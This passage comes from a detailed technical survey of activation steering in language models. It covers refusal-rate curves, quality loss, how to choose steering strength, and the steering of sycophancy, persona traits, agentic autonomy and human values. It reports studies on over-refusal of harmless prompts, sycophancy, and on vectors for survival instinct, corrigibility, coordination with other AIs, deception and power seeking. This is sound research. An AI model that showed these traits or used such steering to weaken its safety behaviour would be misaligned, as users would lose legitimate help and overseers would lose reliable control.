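As steering toward refusal gets stronger, the refusal word "Sorry" becomes more likely and then less likely. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering keeps raising that average because it moves probability toward tokens with a high M. In the example, the average rises from −1.58 without steering to 1.92 at α = 1. Just above α = 1, it passes 2, the M of "Sorry", which then starts losing probability to "Illegal".

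Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token has a peak of this kind. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probability keeps rising, and those with the lowest, whose probability keeps falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it, which leaves a range of strengths at which many of the concept's words are likely and no single word dominates.

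The bottom row of the table shows what happens to the concept as a whole. Its probability never falls as α rises, and it follows an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The S can be lopsided, because its steepness depends on the gap between the average M inside the concept and outside it, and that gap changes with α. A concept that contains none of the extreme tokens fades out in both directions. (The researchers describe such a concept as returning to its unsteered probability, but the limit in their own theorem is zero.)

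### What each step costs

The theory measures damage by cross-entropy loss. To compute it, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over a large body of text. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so von Rütte and colleagues were tracking the same quantity. For small α, the result is

added loss ≈ ½ × V × α²

where V is the variance of M among the tokens that could plausibly follow a prompt, averaged over prompts. A vector that strongly favours some plausible tokens over others therefore does more damage than one that treats them alike. The formula has no term in α alone because training has already brought the loss to its minimum, and a smooth curve is flat at its lowest point.

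Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades a model's overall performance, which follows if the model is perfectly trained and the text is like its training data. Steering can still improve performance on a particular task where the original model does poorly. For example, Li and colleagues made Alpaca more truthful by steering it.

An invented example puts the benefit and the cost side by side. Suppose the probability that a model refuses a certain kind of request is

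P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(4 − 8α))

and suppose the added loss grows with α² over the whole range, counted in units of the loss at α = 0.25.

| α | P(refuse) | Increase since the previous row | Added loss | Increase since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | | 0 | |
| 0.25 | 12% | 10 points | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38 points | 4 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 88% | 38 points | 9 | 5 |
| 1 | 98% | 10 points | 16 | 7 |

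Refusal rises by 96 points as α goes from 0 to 1, and 76 of those points come between 0.25 and 0.75. Doubling α from 0.25 to 0.5 quadruples the loss. The first and last quarters of the range each add ten points of refusal, but the last quarter adds seven times as much loss. Making a usual behaviour nearly certain therefore adds too much loss for the small gain in refusal.

The security developer wants less refusal, so she would use a negative α and move down a curve like this one. If her assistant now refuses nearly all questions about attachments, it starts on the flat top of the curve. Small negative values of α would seem to do nothing at first, and slightly stronger ones might then have a large effect.

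### Very large strengths

The α² rule can't hold indefinitely as steering strength rises, because real models normalise activations, a step the simplified model leaves out. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do this before each layer's computations and again before choosing a token. Normalising roughly means rescaling each activation to a standard length while keeping its direction.

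If the steering vector is (3, 0) and two prompts have the activations (1.2, 0.7) and (−2, 5), steering with α = 1 moves the activations to (4.2, 0.7) and (1, 5). Rescaled to length 1, these are (0.99, 0.16) and (0.20, 0.98), which are still easy to tell apart. With α = 100, the rescaled activations are (1.00, 0.00) and (1.00, 0.02), so the information that distinguished the prompts is almost gone.

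Later layers also add outputs to the residual stream, but each layer receives a normalised input, so those outputs stay limited in size while αv keeps growing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the model's output approaches fixed token probabilities that depend on v and not on the prompt. The loss then stops rising because these probabilities barely change as α increases further.

At an extreme setting, a refusal vector makes the model produce whichever tokens the normalised vector makes most likely, whatever the user asked, so the model won't necessarily refuse everything. At strengths well below that, the text may already collapse into repetition or nonsense, which is called degeneration.

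### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion. They steered toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy and mathematics. Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts in the voice of each concept. They usually subtracted the average activation over 500 texts that the model to be steered had generated from an empty prompt.

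The prediction about loss matched the results best. In every model, loss on a million tokens of web text was lowest around α = 0, rose as α moved away from zero in either direction, and levelled off at large strengths. MMLU scores fell as the researchers steered harder toward "evil".

Of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200, most rose and fell in probability as predicted, while a few kept rising. With steering in middle or late layers, these tokens usually fitted the concept, such as "happiness" and "ecstatic" for joy. With steering in early layers, they were often unrelated to it.

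The experiments gave less support to the S-curve prediction, which the researchers call "partially verified (more often true than false)". At each strength, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. The curves were erratic for early layers, less consistent for Llama 2 than for the other models, and messier for "lying" than for "joy". In some cases, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the output degenerated before the concept became established.

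Part of the trouble was that the judge's instructions were to count any word linked to the concept, even in nonsensical text, so a high score at a large α could come from a stream of related words. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the score rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had accepted as evil. Stricter instructions with counterexamples removed most of that early rise. A developer who measures refusal by searching for apologies could get a misleading curve in the same way.

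Refusal was not among the twelve concepts, so the best evidence on its curve comes from other work. With most of the vectors that Joad and colleagues added to Gemma 2 9B, over-refusal rose steeply up to α = 60, where it was already near its maximum. This looks like the steep part and flat top of an S-curve. In Llama 3 8B, their general-safety vector raised over-refusal only from 26% to 31% between α = 0 and α = 1, but at α = 2.5 the model refused every harmless prompt. The two lower figures are rough because the refusal rates in that table don't match its accuracy column, but most of the increase in Llama evidently happened between α = 1 and α = 2.5.

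### Why α has no common unit

Joad and colleagues used α = 100 to steer Gemma 2 9B, 15 for Qwen 7B and 2.5 for Llama 3 8B. They had scaled every steering vector to length 1 before multiplying it by α, so α was the length of what they added, and the vectors' original lengths can't explain the differences between models.

The effect of a steering vector depends on its length relative to the activations it is added to. If a typical activation has a length of 200 in one model and 5 in another, a vector of length 10 is 5% as long as the activation in the first model and twice as long in the second. Activation length varies with depth and between model families, so a fixed α may be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out. Activation length also grows with model size, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept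 Representation Real?* (2026).

*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also reports much larger coefficients for a Gemma model, 200 to 1,200 compared with 8 to 14 for a Llama model under the same protocol. Longer activations in Gemma seem a likelier cause than the paper's main explanation, which is that the two sets of feature vectors follow different length conventions. The paper's steering formula divides each vector by its own length, which should cancel that difference. Longer activations would also fit the results of Joad and colleagues.

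Researchers have tried several ways to give α a more consistent meaning. *From Stories to Features* (2026) rescales the steering vector to the average length of an activation at the steered layer, so α = 0.1 adds a vector a tenth as long as a typical activation. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) uses the length of the average activation, which can be shorter. For example, the activations (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3. Two papers could therefore both report a "normalised" strength of 1 but add vectors of different lengths.

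*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* scales the vector to each token's own activation instead of using one average for all tokens. This makes the effect more even, because adding a fixed vector turns short activations more than long ones. For example, adding (3, 0) turns (0, 3) by 45 degrees but turns (0, 30) by less than 6. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) examines methods that set the final angle directly and then restore the activation's original length. Von Rütte and colleagues also restored the length after adding their vector, because they found that this mattered in practice.

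Developers have some reason to keep steering vectors at their original length, as *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately does. With a difference-in-means vector, α = 1 then moves an activation by exactly the difference found in the data. Measuring strength in this unit shows how far a setting goes beyond ordinary variation in the behaviour, while measuring it as a fraction of activation length shows how much steering disturbs the model's computation, so it is useful to record both.

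In none of these units does the same strength guarantee the same effect on behaviour. Two vectors of the same relative length can change a refusal decision by different amounts, because the effect also depends on how later layers use the direction. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) expresses strength as a multiple of average activation length and still defines separate weak, intermediate and strong settings for every combination of model and layer. A single number also leaves out how long steering lasts. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes some rules that apply a constant strength to only the first few tokens, and others that reduce the strength as the answer gets longer.

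### Choosing a strength

Since no value of α carries over from one model to another, developers have to find it by testing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest doing this in two steps:

1. Raise α until the output clearly degenerates, for example until a few tokens take nearly all the probability or different prompts get the same answer. The largest setting before that point is the upper limit.
2. Below that limit, choose the α that brings out the behaviour most while keeping the loss in quality within a fixed budget.

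Von Rütte and colleagues' results show how much the first step can matter. They treated a setting as usable while perplexity stayed below 10. The next table gives the largest usable α for the best set-up they found for each concept, and the range of behaviour available within that limit.

| Concept | Model | Largest usable α | Share of answers showing the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Llama 2 | 4 | 24% to 53% |
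| Humour | Llama 2 | 6 | 26% to 84% |
| Truthfulness | Mistral | 32 | 22% to 78% |
| Quality | Mistral | 96 | 0% to 72% |
| Appropriateness | Mistral | 128 | 30% to 73% |
| Compliance | Mistral | 128 | 0% to 98% |

When the researchers steered for creativity, the text deteriorated too far before more than about half of the answers became creative. In theory the S-curve continues to the top, but in practice a model's output may degenerate before it gets there. The researchers found the set-ups by exhaustively searching vectors, layers and strengths, and concluded that nobody could yet predict whether a given set-up would work.

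The budget in the second step must also limit the choice of strength. Joad and colleagues describe a similar rule, which picks the smallest α that makes a model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping over-refusal below a chosen threshold. In Gemma, 10 of their 11 vectors reached 90% refusal at α = 10, but their main results use α = 100, where over-refusal was close to total. The higher setting is useful for showing that the vectors all eventually produce the same behaviour, but a developer following the rule would have stopped at α = 10.

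In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied a stricter version of the procedure to seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj first chose a layer by its effect on behaviour alone and then tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. A setting qualified only if accuracy on each of three benchmarks fell by no more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To be cautious, Raj applied the limit to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. Raj then tested the qualifying setting with the largest effect on new questions, without adjusting it further.

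The effects on behaviour carried over well to new questions. Their rank correlation with the effects on the old questions was 0.945, so the settings that had worked best were generally still the best. The chosen settings were less reliable at staying within the accuracy budget. With a budget of 1 point, only 37.5% of them passed both the behaviour and accuracy tests on new questions, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5.

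A setting could fail the tightest budget because the test was too small to rule out a larger loss, so the low figure doesn't mean that most of those settings lowered accuracy by more than a point. Each benchmark had between 1,172 and 1,500 new questions, so one point is only 12 to 15 answers. A developer would still need a bigger test before she could promise a loss below 1%. Raj also measured behaviour by the probability of one of two given answers, and the effects carried over unevenly to free-form text.

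### Whether a continuous coefficient gives fine control

Because α can take any value, steering seems to let a developer set a model's behaviour as precisely as she likes. Equal steps in α produce very unequal changes in behaviour along the S-curve, but a developer who has measured the curve can look up the α for any rate she wants. In the example with P(refuse), a refusal rate of 30% needs an α of about 0.39. Equal steps in α multiply the odds of refusal by the same factor, which is about 7.4 for each increase of 0.25.

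The steepness in the middle is a bigger problem, because the intermediate refusal rates the developer wants lie there, and small errors in strength change the rate most. If the correct setting is α = 0.5 and hers is off by 0.05, the refusal rate is wrong by 10 points. The same error at α = 0 changes it by less than 1 point. Such errors are hard to avoid, since the curve depends on the model, layer and vector, and individual prompts switch between refusal and compliance at different strengths. A curve she measured on questions about attachments may be off for questions about network scanning.

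Setting a vector's strength accurately controls only the behaviour the vector changes, which may not be the intended one. Von Rütte and colleagues built an appropriateness vector by contrasting examples of an assistant answering harmless requests and refusing toxic ones with examples of the reverse. Steering with it made the models more likely to comply, or to refuse, whatever the user's intent. Within the usable range, the researchers could move Mistral's compliance rate from 0% to 98%, but they found no strength at which the vector produced the expected improvement in the model's judgement about which requests to refuse.

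## Steering sycophancy, character traits and other dispositions

The developer may want to adjust more than refusal. Her assistant might accept a user's wrong diagnosis of an incident just to be agreeable, or keep stopping to ask for permission while working through a task on its own. Researchers have steered both tendencies, along with dozens of personality traits and the values people report in surveys. Steering changes most of these in at least one test, but the effect often disappears in a different test, and vectors built for different dispositions sometimes control the same thing.

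### Seven behaviours in Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues steered seven behaviours: refusal, sycophancy, corrigibility, coordination with other AIs, hallucination, survival instinct and myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later). They took most of these from Anthropic's questions about risks from advanced AI.

They also ran a free-text version of the multiple-choice test, in which the model wrote its own reply without answer options and GPT-4 rated how much of the behaviour the reply showed. The paper gives the rating scale as 1 to 10, but several averages are below 1, so GPT-4 must have given some zeros. The multiple-choice figures below are again average probabilities. They come from the 13-billion-parameter model, and the free-text figures come from the 7-billion-parameter one. The columns −1, 0 and +1 show results with the vector subtracted, without steering,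 and with the vector added.

| Behaviour | Choice, −1 | Choice, 0 | Choice, +1 | Text, −1 | Text, 0 | Text, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
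| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Subtracting the steering vector lowered the scores for corrigibility, hallucination, myopic reward and survival instinct, and adding it raised them, in both the multiple-choice and free-text tests. Refusal clearly followed the same pattern in the multiple-choice test but didn't change in free text. For sycophancy, adding the vector doubled the free-text score from a very low starting point, but in the multiple-choice test both adding and subtracting it made the sycophantic answer slightly less likely. Panickssery and colleagues describe the multiple-choice effects as consistent across all seven behaviours, but the sycophancy figures for the larger model don't support this.

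Some of the disagreement between formats may come from the difference in model size. Even so, a developer who saw only the multiple-choice results would conclude that steering works on refusal but not on sycophancy, and one who saw only the free-text results would conclude the opposite.

Vectors computed from the base Llama 2 7B model, before chat training, also steered the chat version, especially at layers 10 to 15. Chat training may therefore have changed how strongly the model shows some dispositions, along directions it already had.

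### Persona vectors and fifty behaviours

Matched questions take work to write, and a vector computed from answer letters may not generalize to ordinary text. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced an automated method for computing what they call persona vectors. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that generates contrasting responses from a description of a trait and then filters them. Persona vectors are also difference-in-means vectors, but they are computed from whole responses instead of single letters. Researchers can use them to monitor a trait as well as to change it.

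Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied this kind of extraction to 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts to bring it out and five to bring out its opposite or something neutral, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. They added the resulting vector at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

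As steering strength rose from 1 to 20, the trait score typically climbed, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, tracing an inverted U rather than an S-curve. Coherence and relevance fell from the start. The trait score probably dropped because the text had degenerated too far for a judge to recognise a personality in it.

How well steering worked depended on the type of behaviour:

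| Category | Examples | Average trait score |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 |
| Misalignment behaviours | deception, sycophancy, power seeking | 71.3 |
| Persona archetypes | pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 |

Results for the fifth category, style and formatting, varied a lot. The vector for double spacing worked, while the one for capital letters often did worse than a plain instruction. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a tendency the model already has but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. However, the model scored 89.1 on public figures when a prompt asked for them, so it did have that knowledge.

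Their own data partly contradict this account. In the experiments on steering strength, persona archetypes and style cues peaked highest, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner. Public figures came last in both rankings, so their last place is more reliable than the order of the other categories.

High trait scores also came with a loss of answer quality. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, so a model could score high for extraversion while ignoring the question. Steering raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points compared with prompting, which Bas and Novak take as a sign that this failure is easy to amplify. The result is hard to interpret, however, because an answer that doesn't address the question can look like a hallucination, and GPT-4.1 may have scored some degenerated text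 that way.

Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no relationship between how well a vector works and how far apart the examples with and without the behaviour lie (r = −0.045). They describe this separation in one place as a distance between activations and in another as a difference in trait scores, so it isn't clear which of the two failed to predict success. With a sample of 50, there could still be a weak correlation, but not one strong enough to help a developer choose vectors in advance. For the vegan persona, vectors computed from more examples could be used at higher strengths before quality collapsed.

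### Borrowed vectors for sycophancy

If separation doesn't matter much, perhaps the examples needn't be about the behaviour. Kelkar and colleagues tested this on sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They used role vectors from a public library, which were made without any data about sycophancy. Each vector is the difference in means between the model's activations when playing a role and when acting as its usual assistant. Three of the roles were critical (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) and three were conformist (Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator). For comparison, they computed a targeted sycophancy vector from about 2,000 labelled question pairs.

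The test used 300 philosophical questions. In each, a user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees with the user. Gemma picked option A 93% of the time, so the researchers showed every question in both orders. They measured sycophancy in two ways. One was the share of questions on which the model preferred the agreeing answer, which was 59.7% for Gemma and 84% for Qwen without steering. The other was a log ratio:

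sycophancy score = log(probability of the agreeing answer) − log(probability of the other answer)

A score of 0 means both answers are equally likely, and a score of 1 means the agreeing answer is about 2.7 times as likely. The next table gives the change each vector causes at its chosen strength, with rates in percentage points.

| Vector | Gemma, score | Gemma, rate | Qwen, score | Qwen, rate |
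|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Average of ten random vectors | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

Kelkar and colleagues emphasise the score, by which the critical roles averaged 68% of the targeted vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. The pattern reverses in the rates, where the roles did slightly better than the targeted vector on Gemma (9.2 points against 8.9) but had only about 62% of its effect on Qwen (13.0 against 20.9). The score can fall a long way without changing which answer the model prefers, as evidently happened with the Judge vector on Qwen.

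The random vectors test whether any push of the same size would have worked. On Gemma it wouldn't, because the effects of all three critical roles lie 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. On Qwen they lie only 1.0 to 1.7 beyond it. The targeted vector looks little better on Qwen, where random vectors at the same strength lowered the score by 1.10, more than half as much as the targeted vector did. Kelkar and colleagues accept that part of the effect on Qwen may be a general sensitivity to disturbance. Without this control the Qwen scores would have looked like the stronger result, but few other studies of dispositions report it.

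A role's name didn't reliably predict how steering with its vector would affect sycophancy. Steering toward conformist roles didn't reliably increase sycophancy, although Qwen had little room to become more sycophantic. Steering toward two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen it was steering away from them that reduced it. A developer who reuses an existing vector therefore still has to test it. Kelkar and colleagues used sycophancy questions to choose the strength and sign of every vector.

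All the role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the targeted vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. This doesn't establish that the vectors work through separate mechanisms, because the work on refusal showed that perpendicular vectors can still influence the same decision.

A model that disagrees with everything would also pass a test of sycophancy, so the researchers gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. It gave the correct fact for all 16 when steered with the Skeptic or Judge vector, as it did without steering. Three answers were unclear when it was steered with the Devil's Advocate vector. Sixteen claims graded by a single AI reviewer can rule out only a gross failure. The philosophical questions also have no agreed answers, so the developer would still have to test whether a Skeptic vector makes her assistant correct a user's mistaken diagnosis.

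### Five traits and one decision

Kelkar and colleagues found that several unrelated vectors produced the same result. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, also got mostly the same result when trying to produce five different ones. The paper steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, using about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token. The model acted as an agent in 50 scenarios and could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user a question.

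The five traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. Yap built the vectors in three steps:

1. Run the model on prompts that should bring out a trait and on prompts that should suppress it, and convert the activations into sparse autoencoder features.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart from those features.
3. Use the autoencoder's decoder to turn the classifier's weights back into a direction in the residual stream.

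Without steering, the agent was hesitant. It used no tools in 38% of scenarios, and 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. As steering strength rose, the vectors changed this behavior in three ways.

Autonomy rose and then fell as the steering strength α increased. At α = 2, the agent's questions fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario, while its other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. At α = 5, the agent made no tool calls in any scenario. Deference followed a similar curve, with a narrower usable range of α.

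The vector for tool use had the opposite of its intended effect at α = 2, where the share of scenarios without any tool calls rose to 58%. At α = 3 the share fell to 26%, and the agent made 4.26 calls per scenario, 88% of them web searches. A developer who stopped raising α when tool use first dropped would have missed this setting, though she may not want an agent that searches compulsively.

Persistence and risk calibration only suppressed behaviour. The agent asked fewer questions as α rose, but it didn't do anything else instead.

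Yap then measured how each vector affected the other traits. The next table shows the effects at α = 2 as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

| Vector added | Never asks the user | Number of other tool calls | Share of calls that run code or write files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
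| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Every vector made the agent less likely to ask the user, and none had its strongest effect on its own trait. Yap concludes that the five traits share one agency axis, which runs from deferring to the user to acting independently. The choice of vector mainly affects which action the agent takes. With the autonomy vector, for example, 48% of tool calls ran code, compared with 5% with the tool-use vector.

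The first column makes this axis look stronger than it is, because an agent that makes no tool calls never asks the user and so counts as fully autonomous. The two vectors with the highest figures in that column only suppressed behaviour, and their effect on other tool calls was not statistically significant. Yap's measure of deference is also just the first column with the sign reversed. The evidence for a shared axis comes mainly from the other three vectors, which did make the agent act more.

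Oddly, adding the deference vector also made the agent ask less, which Yap counts as less deference. This may be because the contrasting prompts defined deference partly as following instructions literally and not challenging them, and an agent that does this may proceed without asking.

The vectors were nearly perpendicular (the highest cosine similarity was 0.086), but most come from different layers, which makes them hard to compare. If the axis is real, it is a pattern in behaviour rather than a single direction in activation space. As with refusal, many directions would influence one decision, in this case whether to ask or to act.

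Risk calibration also shows that a classifier can predict a trait well without yielding a vector that controls it. Its classifier was about as accurate as the one for tool use (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), and both used the same layer and the same autoencoder. The tool-use vector made the agent act more, but the risk vector didn't. This is an unusually clear example of the gap Zou and colleagues had warned about between reading a trait from a model's activations and controlling it.

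In Qwen, the only model Yap tested, the autonomy vector had a significant effect when applied only while the model read the prompt, but not when applied only while it generated text. Panickssery and colleagues changed Llama 2's behaviour by steering only tokens after the prompt, so the lack of a significant effect during generation may be specific to Qwen's design, in which three of every four layers carry a running summary of the text forward.

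### Human values

Autonomy and deference are close to what people call values, and several groups have tried to steer values directly. Most of them use psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges basic human values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), support each other, while opposite values, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict. Versions of the theory distinguish 10, 19 or 20 values. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) uses the ten-value version and adjusts steering strength for each token.

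In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) steered 20 values using about 26,000 examples. Each example has a question and two answers, one that expresses a value and one that is neutral about it. Steering succeeds if the model chooses the value-laden answer more often. Success shows that a vector can make a value more prominent, but the test never requires the model to give up one value for another.

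The researchers also checked whether the vectors reproduce Schwartz's circle. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the similarities between the best method's vectors had a rank correlation of 0.51 with those the theory predicts. In the instruction-tuned version, which developers are more likely to use, the correlation was 0.33. Vectors optimised directly for the desired answers steered about as well but showed no sign of the circle. So success at steering a value doesn't show that the vector represents how that value relates to others.

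Abootorabi and colleagues report that steering toward one value with the better-structured vectors raises compatible values and suppresses opposing ones. Their measure is relative, because they first subtract each vector's average effect and each value's average change. Suppose steering toward power raises achievement by 10 points and benevolence by 4, and the average rise is 7. The adjusted figures would be +3 and −3, so benevolence would look suppressed although it had risen. Even a real fall in benevolence would mean only that the model chose benevolent answers over neutral ones less often.

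Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested more realistic conflicts in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They had a language model write 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice and two values conflict. They took the value profiles of 152 people from a survey. For each person and scenario, they picked the two relevant values that mattered most to that person and added the vectors for both while Llama 3.1 8B wrote its advice.

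GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly the advice expressed each value on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers compared the order of these ratings with the order of the person's own values. The average rank correlation was 0.131 without steering and 0.336 with steering alone. Scores for the logic of the advice fell from 3.995 to 3.46 out of 5.

The fit was worst for people who prioritized self-enhancement values such as power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values are harder to steer because they run against the model's cautious, prosocial defaults. Their figures suggest, however, that these users ended up with a worse fit mainly because the model started further from them, not because steering had less effect. In the two groups of users where the unsteered model fitted worst, with correlations of −0.04, steering raised the correlation by 0.19 and 0.26, close to the average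 gain of about 0.21.

The scenarios force a choice between two values, but the ratings don't record what the model chose. A response could discuss ambition and status at length, then recommend turning down a promotion to spend more time with family, and it would still score high for achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they aim to match the priorities a response expresses, not to predict people's decisions. A judge could also have recorded the model's choice, since every scenario comes with two opposing answers.

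### Vectors that don't separate the values

Even a test of choices would be hard to interpret if the vectors for different values were nearly the same. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) had this problem with 21 values that an organisation might set for its AI systems, such as integrity, confidentiality and innovation. They first computed each value's vector from responses that followed all the values relevant to a workplace scenario and responses that violated them. The vectors for integrity, compliance and accountability had cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94. These vectors represented general obedience to rules, so changing the mixture of vectors could hardly change which value the model favoured.

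The researchers then changed the examples by giving the model the same scenario twice, once with a prompt listing every relevant value and once with one value left out. They kept a pair only if the omission made the second response fail on that value and the response still met at least half of the others. This left between 384 and 803 pairs per model, out of about 2,965 candidates. For the three values above, the similarities fell to between 0.09 and 0.45 in absolute value.

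Steering Qwen2.5-7B with only the new vectors relevant to a scenario worked less well than steering with a single mixture of all of them, though it should have worked best if the vectors gave separate control of each value. The model followed every relevant value in 60.2% of scenarios with only the relevant vectors, 62.4% with the mixture, and 60.8% without steering. The two steering methods also weight the vectors differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using only the relevant ones. Mittal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that less overlap isn't enough to control each value independently.

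Ethical theories may have the same problem. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), whose title states its finding, scores how far each response applies each of two competing frameworks. Scoring only the intended framework could make a general increase in moral language look like a shift from one theory to the other.

### What "value strength" could mean

In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a model steered with an altruism vector plays economic games, including the Dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of up to $100 to give to another. The player keeps the rest, so giving more directly conflicts with its own interest. Steering toward altruism changed the amounts given as well as the model's language.

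Steering away from altruism was much less effective. It made the model slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but beyond that its offers rose again. At high strengths in either direction, the model's stated reasoning sometimes didn't match its final choice, so a developer who judged the setting by the reasoning alone could be wrong about the behaviour.

As with refusal, a constant push could produce a larger gift without giving the other player's interests more weight. Suppose a player gives away a certain sum when

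w × what the recipient gains + k is greater than the cost

where w is the weight of the recipient's interests and k is a fixed liking for generous gestures. Unsteered, w is 0.5 and k is 0. Steering could double w, or it could leave w alone and raise k to 5. The table shows how much the recipient would have to gain before the player gives.

| Setting | Gift that costs $10 | Gift that costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
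| Unsteered (w = 0.5, k = 0) | more than $20 | more than $200 |
| Doubled weight (w = 1, k = 0) | more than $10 | more than $100 |
| Fixed push (w = 0.5, k = 5) | more than $10 | more than $190 |

Steering that adds a fixed push and steering that doubles the weight w look identical when the gifts are small. They differ only when the stakes change, because the fixed push matters less as the stakes grow, while the doubled weight applies at every scale. Abootorabi and colleagues measured how often a model picks a value-laden answer, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured how strongly its advice expresses a value. Either could reasonably be called "value strength", but neither reveals w. To test w in the security assistant, researchers would have to vary the harm and the benefit of requests separately and find the point at which the assistant changes its answer.

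## Why one setting works differently on different prompts

A refusal rate is an average over many prompts, so it can rise smoothly even when the response to each prompt changes abruptly. Suppose the developer steers her assistant toward refusal and tests five prompts. As α rises, the responses switch from answers to refusals at 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.4, one prompt at each value.

| α | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
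|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Refusal rate | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

At α = 1.5 the refusal rate is 60% because the model always refuses three of the five prompts and always answers the other two. Raising α from 1.4 to 1.6 changes none of these outcomes, and raising it from 1.6 to 1.8 reverses only one. With several hundred prompts, these steps would look like a smooth S-curve.

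In practice, the switch can be less sharp because most assistants pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. Near its switching point, a prompt may get a refusal in some runs and an answer in others. A refusal rate of 60% could therefore also come from five prompts that each get a refusal in 60% of runs. The developer can tell the two cases apart only by running each prompt several times.

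### Switching points on harmless prompts

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) looked for the switching points of individual prompts in Tülu-3-8B, an open model with public fine-tuning data. They steered it toward refusal on three sets of 100 harmless prompts. The Alpaca set contained everyday requests, while the XSTest and OR-Bench sets contained requests that resemble harmful ones. The model always chose the most likely next token, so each prompt had one response at each steering strength. A language model judged whether that response was a refusal.

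The researchers repeated this with seven steering vectors, each built from a different safety dataset. The next table gives the lowest and highest refusal rates among the seven. The last column gives the median strength, on the paper's own scale, at which a prompt first switched.

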